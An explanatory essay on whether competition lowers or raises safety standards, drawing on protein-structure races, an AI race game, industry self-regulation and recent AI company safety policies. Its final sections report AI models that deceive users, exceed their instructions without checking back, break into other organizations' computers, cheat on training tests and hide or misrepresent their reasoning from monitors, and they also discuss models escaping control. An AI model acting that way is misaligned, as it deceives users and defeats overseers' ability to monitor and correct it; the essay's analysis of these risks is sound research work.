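Most of these scientists grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the protein that fits the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein combined three scores into one index of quality. The first is resolution, which measures how much detail the X-ray data contain. The second is how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third is the share of the protein's building blocks that are bent at implausible angles in the model. The archive calculates or checks all three scores, so scientists cannot inflate them.

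Hill and Stein then estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the first paper on its structure. They used only facts available before the project began, such as the type of protein, the number of earlier papers about it and the organism it came from. These facts explained about 18% of the variation in citations, so the measure is rough. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

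Hill and Stein could observe a race when two teams had each uploaded a structure of the same protein before either structure became public. High-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of such a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

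Because important proteins might be harder to study, Hill and Stein accounted for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality. The gap shrank by only about 10%. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, since careless scientists might choose famous proteins, and a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained.

### Scientists with less reason to race

The best evidence that competition caused the gap comes from structural-genomics groups. These publicly funded teams aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to worry about a rival publishing first. If important proteins were simply harder, these groups should have had the same trouble with them, but they did not.

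For low-potential proteins, the structural-genomics groups and the ordinary teams produced work of similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but faster among the ordinary teams. The ordinary teams also spent less time on important proteins, while the structural-genomics groups spent more.

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
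| High- and low-potential proteins, ordinary teams | More than 2 months faster | 0.7 lower |
| The same, after subtracting the difference among structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months faster | 0.4 lower |
| Human and other proteins, ordinary teams | About 2 months faster | 0.2 lower |

Hill and Stein prefer the 0.4 estimate. They consider it conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too. The estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty of important proteins affected both kinds of team equally. This assumption is plausible but hard to check, since the structural-genomics groups mostly worked on smaller and less studied proteins.

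The last row instead compares human proteins with other proteins. Human proteins attract more competition because they are useful in medicine, but they are no larger or more complex. The lower quality of the work on them therefore points to competition as the cause, unless human proteins differ in some other way that matters.

Structures that ended up in a race had almost the same quality as those that did not, which at first seems to weaken Hill and Stein's argument. They respond that scientists react to the threat of a rival whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of competitive pressure. This is reasonable in such a secretive field, but it means that their case rests on indirect measures of competition.

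They therefore also ran a survey experiment, in which 309 structural biologists considered imaginary projects. Half learned that their project would probably appear in a top journal, and the other half in a middling one. On average, the first group estimated a 72% chance that they had a rival, and the second group 57%. In a separate question, scientists who believed a rival was almost certainly at work planned to submit their paper after 11 months, while those who thought they were probably alone planned to submit after 17.

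The same scientists planned only slightly fewer quality checks when they expected a rival. Their average score on a list of six checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was 3.4% lower. This figure could be too low, because people may not like to admit that they would skip a check. It could also mean that scientists save time mostly in other ways. When Hill and Stein asked scientists in other fields, such as immunology and optics, the answers usually pointed in the same direction, but fewer than one in ten of those they contacted responded.

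### Repairing rushed work

Rushed structures can limit other scientists' work. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but drug design usually requires more detail. About 35% of the ordinary teams' structures fell short of the resolution commonly cited as a threshold for drug design.

Later teams made up most of the quality lost to racing. Hill and Stein compared the best version of each protein eventually uploaded with the quality they would have expected from a structural-genomics group, and found that the later versions closed about 75% of the gap. On average, the first improvement took 3.1 years and the best version took 4.1.

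These repairs took a lot of work because a better structure usually requires new crystals, new X-ray data and a new model. Suppose a team could produce a good structure in a year, but rushes and publishes a poor one after six months. A second team then spends a year producing the good one. Together they have spent 18 months on a structure the first team could have produced in 12.

Replacing a typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeat structures, depending on what they included, which implies a total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Other estimates of the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper figures probably overstate the cost of racing, since they include repeats that did not improve on the original, and some scientists would have repeated a structure anyway. Hill and Stein also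 did not subtract the benefits of competition, such as earlier discoveries and greater effort.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding this waste. If one team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish the work alone. Growing the crystals is the most uncertain step, so several teams could compete on that and the winner could then take its time. But nobody could enforce the custom, and it broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

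### How much the loser keeps

The pressure to rush depends on how much a scientist loses by finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this loss in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank. In each race, the losing team had already uploaded its structure when the winner's became public. Uploads stay secret until publication, so the losers had finished their work independently and usually did not know they were about to lose.

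About 85% of losing teams published, compared with 88% of winners. Losing teams were about 20% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years. The loser therefore got 44% of the pair's citations, far more than the zero assumed in many models of innovation races.

Losers received about as many citations as winners when the two structures became public within a month of each other, but about half as many after an eight-month gap. Losing such a race, which scientists call being scooped, also seemed to affect careers. Over the next five years, scooped scientists' other work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for those early in their careers. Winners were somewhat more likely to work at top universities, which could explain part of the differences, but accounting for such advantages barely changed the results for the papers themselves.

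Scientists expect a much worse outcome. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, Hill and Stein asked how many citations a scooped paper would receive if the winner's received 100. The average answer was 41, a 59% penalty. The scientists also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. The rate in the data was about 3%, or 8% for projects similar to the one in the survey.

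The first study's model shows how much these beliefs could matter. Suppose a scientist has a rival who is equally likely to have started at any time within a year before or after, and both plan to spend the same time on the project. Each month of delay then lowers the scientist's chance of winning by 1/24, or about 4.2 percentage points. The cost of that delay depends on how the winner and the loser share the credit:

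| Division of credit | Winner's share | Loser's share | Cost of a month's delay, as a share of the expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in the data | 56% | 44% | 1.0% |
| What scientists expect | 71% | 29% | 3.5% |
| Winner takes all | 100% | 0% | 8.3% |

A scientist who knew how rewards are actually divided would keep improving a project as long as another month made it at least 1% better, while one who shared the survey respondents' beliefs would stop once a month's gain fell below 3.5%. Better information about what losers receive might therefore reduce rushing without any change in the rewards. Some journals have also tried to change the rewards by promising to treat scooped papers like any others.

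### A larger prize, or an error nobody can repair

The 0.4 standard deviations lost in structural biology could be a poor guide to AI, because the prize for finishing first may be very different. If the winner of an AI race took everything, the last row of the table would apply, and developers would stop improving safety much sooner than scientists stop improving a structure. If developers who finish later also do well, the actual prize may be closer to the one in the first row, though AI companies could overestimate it as badly as the scientists did.

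Whether a mistake can be repaired matters even more. A poor protein structure mainly wastes money and time, and another team can replace it. If a rushed AI system caused a catastrophe, there might be no later version to close 75% of the gap, so even a small loss of quality could matter enormously. Suppose haste raises the chance of a serious error from 1% to 2%. Among 100 protein structures, about one more would need replacing, at a cost of $120,000. For an AI system whose failure would be permanent, the same increase would add one percentage point to the chance of losing everything.

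As in the AI race models, developers might be more careful if they expected an irreparable error to harm them. The Protein Data Bank offers no evidence on how much more careful they would be, because publishing a rough structure doesn't endanger the scientist who publishes it.

### An AI race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a game that resembles those models. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and each could see the other's previous choices. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned a larger immediate payment. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of being the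 last.

The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it. But a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting any data, and the results did not support them. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. They also expected participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

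The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe earns 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once takes a small risk to win the whole prize. The expected total is then about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60%, and about 99 if it is 90%. Choosing Unsafe once is therefore almost equally tempting in both cases, although choosing it in every round would give a much lower expected total at 90% than at 60%.

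Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a 10% maximum, and this group did behave differently from the other two. According to their statistics, participants chose Unsafe more often when the risk was this low, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Because they chose these analyses after the original hypotheses had failed, the results are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by about 1.8, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the figure was about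 57%, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates imply a slight effect in the opposite direction. The finding agrees with AI race models in which the weakest teams take the most risk, but confirming it would require a new experiment.

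### Does competition make people behave worse?

In the AI race game, players who make unsafe choices risk only their own earnings. Other experiments have tested whether competition makes people behave less morally, which is closer to the problem of an AI company that endangers the public.

These experiments had given conflicting answers, possibly because their designs differed so much. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) therefore asked many research teams to design their own tests of the same question. They then randomly assigned about 18,000 participants to 45 of the designs and combined the results.

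On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied considerably across experimental designs. This spread was about 1.6 times the typical standard error for a single design, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the differences. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could have found substantial harm or none, depending on the design.

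That is a good reason to be cautious about the AI race game, which also used a single design. A different prize, a longer race or another way of calculating risk might have produced different behavior. The small average effect also counts against the idea that competition reliably makes people abandon their principles. But small changes could add up if many people in a company each cut corners slightly.

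### From players to companies

Games like these are useful for testing whether people respond to incentives as a model assumes. Researchers can choose the rules, assign people to groups at random and observe every decision, which they cannot do with AI companies. If participants had ignored their rivals completely, that would have been a reason to doubt models in which everyone reacts to everyone else.

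The AI race game cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk. To measure the effect of competition, they would have needed a group that played alone, or one in which finishing first brought no extra reward.

The game also cannot show whether people follow rivals to less safety more readily than to more safety. Participants who followed their rivals to Unsafe also tended to follow them back to Safe, and because there are only two choices, a single number describes both reactions.

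Companies also differ from individuals playing online for small amounts of money. They have lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, and they make decisions over years instead of minutes. These differences could make a company more careful than a participant who can switch to Unsafe with one click. But a company also has investors and much larger rewards at stake, and an employee who worries about safety may not have the authority to slow a project down.

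The Protein Data Bank is better evidence about such organizations because it records what professionals did when their careers were at stake. But most of the teams were small, and a lead scientist could spend another month on a project without asking a board of directors.

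## When competition raised standards

Structural biologists gained by rushing, but competition can also reward careful work. A company may have to meet strict rules to sell in a valuable market. It may suffer when a careless rival ruins the reputation of the whole industry, or it may win customers by being visibly safer. Any of these pressures can start a race to the top, and some AI companies say they are leading one.

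### Strict rules in a large market

When California tightened its limits on car exhaust, most other American states soon followed. David Vogel named this pattern the California effect. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, describe how it works:

1. A large market adopts a strict rule for everything sold there.
2. Producers elsewhere change their products to keep their access to that market.
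3. One design is usually cheaper to make than several, so they sell the stricter version in other markets too.
4. Having paid for the change, they lobby for the same rule at home so that their rivals must also pay.

German carmakers had gone through these steps by the 1980s. Half of the cars that Germany exported to the United States went to California, so German companies adapted to its emission limits. They then joined environmental groups to lobby for similar limits in Germany and the rest of the European Community, because they did not want to compete with cheaper, dirtier imports. Germany was a large market too, which put pressure on carmakers in other European countries.

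The third step depends on costs. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 300,000 of them in the strict market, and a cleaner car costs $100 more to make. Selling only the cleaner version adds $70 million to the cost of the other 700,000 cars. If making and licensing two versions would cost an extra $90 million, the carmaker will sell the cleaner one everywhere. If it would cost $50 million, it will make both, and the strict rule will have no effect elsewhere.

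Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, describes a global version of this process, the Brussels effect, in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide without the EU negotiating or threatening anyone. Sometimes other governments then adopt the rules as well. She sets five conditions:

- The market must be too valuable for companies to abandon.
- Its regulators must have the expertise to write rules and the power to exclude companies that break them.
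- Its rules must be the strictest, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too.
- The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away. European consumers stay in Europe, but a bank can shift its trading to another country to avoid a tax.
- Companies must find it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different places.

Dow Chemical met the last condition when it decided to make all its products comply with EU chemical rules wherever it sold them. American carmakers did not meet the first condition because they sold almost no cars in the EU. Its rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals therefore had little effect on them, although Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted. Even exhaust limits don't always spread, because some carmakers use different technologies for different markets. The reach of the EU's AI rules depends on the same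 conditions.

Bradford also points out that other governments often keep their own weaker rules. In those cases, companies reluctantly comply with one strict regulator and nobody tries to outdo anyone else, so this is not quite a race to the top.

### Why product rules travel more easily

Rules about a product spread more easily than rules about how a company makes it. A regulator can test a car's exhaust, but cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory fired workers for joining a union. World Trade Organization rules also make it easier for a country to refuse a product that fails its product standards than one whose maker mistreats workers. And a company can follow strict labor rules in one country and lax ones in another without redesigning its product.

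Greenhill and colleagues tested whether labor rights spread through trade, using data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. For each country, they averaged the labor rights scores of the countries it exported to, giving more weight to those that bought more.

When the average score for customers' labor laws rose by one point, the exporter's score rose by about 0.2 points after one year and 0.3 after three, on a scale from 0 to 28.5. If the customers' improvement is permanent, the one-year estimates imply an eventual gain of about 0.56 points. The total amount a country traded had no significant effect, so where it exported seemed to matter more.

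The effect on how countries actually treated workers was much weaker. It was about 0.13 points after three years, and Greenhill and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero before then. One possible reason is that foreign buyers can read a country's labor laws but may never see inside its factories.

Greenhill and colleagues acknowledge that the results could also fit a race to the bottom. Average labor standards in these countries fell slightly over the period, so trade with strict customers may only have slowed the decline. Most of the variation was between countries rather than within them over time, and countries that export mainly to Europe may have stronger labor laws for reasons unrelated to trade.

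European environmental law also suggests that market access has a limited effect on standards. In Holzinger and Sommerer's data, 97% of changes to product standards made them stricter, but so did 91% of changes to factory standards, which the California effect should not have raised. Countries that traded more did not tighten either kind of standard more often. Free trade was linked to stricter product standards, but the link weakened once they accounted for other influences, such as EU membership. Agreements between governments probably did more to raise standards than the wish to sell in strict markets.

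### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators realized that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. That December, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

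At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and another two weeks on site. Many of the inspectors were on loan from other power companies, which gave them a chance to learn from the plants they visited. INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5.

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant had to shut down. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former nuclear executive compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

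Bad grades also cost money. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for the best sites and required companies to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed INPO with its power to close plants. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems in 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

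Safety improved in the following decades. According to testimony by INPO's president, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year in the 1980s to none at the average reactor in 2010. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Reactors' power output also rose from about 63% of the maximum possible to about 91%, so the safety changes may have helped pay for themselves.

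These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every American plant belonged to it and the NRC was also regulating them all. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. The government regulated the nuclear companies' market, so they faced less economic competition than most businesses and could share what they knew without worrying much about helping a rival.

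### The chemical industry's weaker program

A similar crisis hit chemical companies in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the industry's American trade association created a program called Responsible Care and required all members to join.

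Responsible Care included more than 100 management practices for members to follow but did not specify how much they had to reduce pollution. Companies graded their own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the rules, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked, using data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies, and after the program started they improved more slowly than non-members.

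The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, so they are cautious about claiming that the program did harm. However, that comparison is weak evidence because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. The safest conclusion is that there is no evidence Responsible Care made its members cut pollution faster. The industry's toxic emissions still fell by nearly half, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

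The evidence on accidents is more favorable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that the self-regulation program improved members' safety. Accidents may be easier for the public to notice than gradual emissions, and they can destroy a company's own plant.

### Free riding and sanctions

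A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want the others to be careful, but not necessarily a reason to be careful itself. Suppose an accident would cost an industry $600 million in lost trust, split equally among its companies, and one company could spend $1 million to cut its chance of an accident by five percentage points. That would save the industry an expected $30 million. In an industry of 26 companies, like nuclear power, the company's own share would be about $1.15 million, so the spending would be worthwhile.

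Among 160 companies, about the number in Responsible Care in 1996, the same company's share of the benefit would be only $190,000. It would do better to free ride, saving its money and benefiting from the others' efforts. A penalty of more than about $810,000 for not making the improvement would change its decision. Nuclear companies shared the benefit among fewer members, and they also faced higher premiums, dismissals and shutdowns.

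*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies two problems besides free riding. One is adverse selection, in which careless companies join to hide among better ones. The other is moral hazard, in which members stop trying once they benefit from the program's reputation. Responsible Care's members were unusually dirty, which is consistent with adverse selection.

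The program may even have weakened the pressure that created it, since a trade association can protect its members' reputation without making them any safer. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after the industry's crisis, and less after the industry set up its program.

Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. But certification may achieve little if companies that perform badly face no serious consequences.

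### Customers who can compare quality

Competition can raise quality directly if customers can see it and choose accordingly. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients and makes $2,000 on each, at a price it cannot change. Better care would cost it $150 more per patient, or $15,000 in total. If the hospital's better results attract ten more patients, it earns $18,500 from them, for a net gain of $3,500. If nobody can see the results, it loses $15,000.

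A hospital that attracts extra patients by improving may lose them once its rivals make the same improvement. Every hospital then earns less than before, but none can return to the old standard without losing patients. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the hospitals, but it benefits their patients.

England's National Health Service has tried hospital competition both with and without public information about quality. In 2006, it gave patients a choice of hospitals and information about their quality, and it paid hospitals fixed prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition, without higher costs. A 10% fall in market concentration, a measure of how much a few hospitals dominate an area, was associated with about 3% fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. Heart attack patients rarely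 choose their hospital, so the study treats their survival as a sign of the hospital's general quality.

Competition had the opposite effect in the 1990s, when hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services. Those buyers could see how long patients waited, but the health service did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths from heart attacks, because hospitals put results that buyers could see ahead of those they couldn't.

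Outside monitors can show buyers quality they couldn't otherwise see. Under a trade agreement that ran from 1999 to 2004, the United States let Cambodia export more clothing in return for enforcing its labor laws, and the International Labour Organization monitored its factories. Cambodia earned 80% of its export income from textiles and clothing, and it tried to win customers by presenting itself as free of sweatshops. Several American buyers increased their orders. By contrast, research cited by Greenhill and colleagues found little evidence that Rugmark, a voluntary program against child labor in Indian carpet-making, had much effect. One weakness of such programs is that companies hire their own monitors and can choose lenient ones, as factories in Gujarat did.

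### Conditions for a race to the top

Standards rose most clearly where someone could observe them and a company that fell short lost something it valued.

| Case | Who could see the standard | What a company risked by falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's exhaust limits | Regulators who tested cars | Access to a large market | Carmakers adopted the limits and lobbied for them elsewhere |
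| INPO | Inspectors from other nuclear companies | Higher premiums, dismissals or a shutdown | Large improvements, partly due to other causes |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients with published information | Patients and the income they brought | Fewer deaths where competition was stronger |
| Responsible Care's early years | Mostly the companies themselves | Very little | No faster cuts in pollution |
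| English hospitals in the 1990s | Buyers, who saw waiting times but not death rates | Contracts, but not because of deaths | Shorter waits and more deaths |

The company must also have no cheap way to avoid the standard. Carmakers would have gained nothing from California's rules if they could have sold the same dirty cars there under another label. A nuclear company could not move its reactor to a country without INPO. The upward pressure was weaker where companies could easily separate their markets, as with labor rules.

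Governments helped create these conditions in every clear success. California wrote the exhaust limits, the NRC could close reactors, and the English health service fixed prices and gave patients information. The companies competed or watched one another, but a public authority had made low standards expensive. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a team gains nothing from safety except a lower chance of causing a disaster itself.

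The nuclear and chemical industries both acted only after a serious accident had frightened the public. Three Mile Island was severe enough to threaten every nuclear company, but the industry could still learn from it, which would not be possible after an irreversible catastrophe.

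## AI companies and AI laws under competition

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that AI developers can race to the top, because if one company shows that it can lead the field while taking safety seriously, its rivals will have to do the same. In a race to the bottom, companies would copy their rivals' cuts to safety but not their improvements.

The record is too short for a regression like those on American states, but researchers can examine each change, check whether rivals followed, and judge whether competition, cost, law or technical difficulty best explains the change.

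### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published one in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025.

Rivals followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, but competition may not have been the reason. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, so the deadline explains its timing better than a wish to win customers from Anthropic does. OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic, which looks more like a response to a rival. But OpenAI may also have been responding to the British government, which had asked leading developers to publish their safety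 policies before a summit in November 2023.

Publishing a framework is also easier than carrying it out. Seventeen months is a long time in this industry. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models in September 2026 alone. If good practices take more than a year to spread, several generations of models could come out before the slowest company adopts those practices.

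### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

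The usual argument for such clauses is that a company's safeguards achieve little if a rival offers the same dangerous capability without them. This is more convincing when the danger is misuse than when it is a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose that one unprotected model creates a 4% chance that terrorists will use AI to build a weapon. A second unprotected model may add almost nothing, because the terrorists could already use the first. But each model that could escape is a separate source of risk. Two models that each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe create a combined chance of 7.8%, so a rival's carelessness is no reason for a company to relax its own precautions against escape.

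These clauses explicitly allow the asymmetric response of a race to the bottom, because they let a company lower its standards when its rivals do but don't require it to raise them when its rivals do. They are not evidence that a company has used this permission.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic originally promised more than its rivals did. Its policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

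Anthropic blamed competition when it eased its AI safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quoted a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

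Like state regulators, a company can blame competition for a decision it made for other reasons. Under Anthropic's old rule, once a model reached a certain capability, the company would stop training unless it could be sure the model would be safe. That certainty is hard to achieve with current methods, so the pledge may have been unattractive even without rivals. But competition gave Anthropic more to lose by keeping the pledge, and Anthropic itself cited competition as its reason, so competition is probably the best explanation for the decision.

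*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. But it turned some future commitments, such as a demanding level of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing overall risk assessments and a list of non-binding safety goals.

This is closer to regulatory chill, in which standards fail to rise, than to a race to the bottom. But chill can be dangerous when the risk is growing. Suppose a company has safeguards suited to today's models and has promised to strengthen them before it trains the next generation. If it drops the promise and trains the models anyway, its existing safeguards haven't weakened, but they are too weak for the new models.

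According to GovAI, the new policy also commits Anthropic to matching a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and Anthropic can adopt them at a similar cost. TIME reported that Anthropic also promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a large lead can likewise take more safety precautions. But when several companies are close together, each can avoid having to slow down by denying that it is the leader.

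Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors."

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, after the February change, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. If rivals come to the same conclusion, AI companies could find it harder to persuade each other to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back because it expects its rival to do the same.

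### Shorter tests

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, after previously allowing months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

Automated tests can run thousands of prompts overnight, but some dangers appear only after a tester has spent weeks learning how a model behaves. The length of testing, like the number of inspections at a mine, measures effort rather than results. A better measure would be how many serious problems each company found before release and how many it missed.

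### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Gangwar reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

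Here OpenAI gave up a better product during intense competition, which the teams in the Armstrong model cannot do. The best explanation is that OpenAI had not solved the technical problem of making its AI model behave well enough to meet the company's own standard.

However, shelving the model probably cost OpenAI little. The company had released other models that month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Suppose the shelved model would have earned an extra $200 million before the next one replaced it, and a public failure would have cost $2 billion. Shelving it would then have been profitable if the chance of such a failure was above 10%. A company that expected to lose the whole market by waiting would need a much stronger reason to shelve a model.

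Customers would also have noticed the faults. A model that lies to its users or exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm. The case is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that pleases its customers but creates a small risk of catastrophe for everyone else.

OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. The day after it confirmed the decision, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If those warnings were sound, the company behaved quite differently before and after its failures became public.

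### Models kept inside the company

By November 2026, the debate had moved to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal discussions. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

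The difficulties they described were mainly technical. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat on them. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which makes them harder to monitor.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and that, to improve security, it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model. The delay is better evidence of restraint than the statements because Anthropic lost time by it. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would still choose profits over safety.

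Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow the race. A company can keep its strongest model unreleased and still use it to help build the next one. It loses some revenue but may keep its lead. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged part of the problem, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." Whether companies delay training and internal use is more relevant to modeling an AI race, but there is much less public evidence about that.

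### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

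- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
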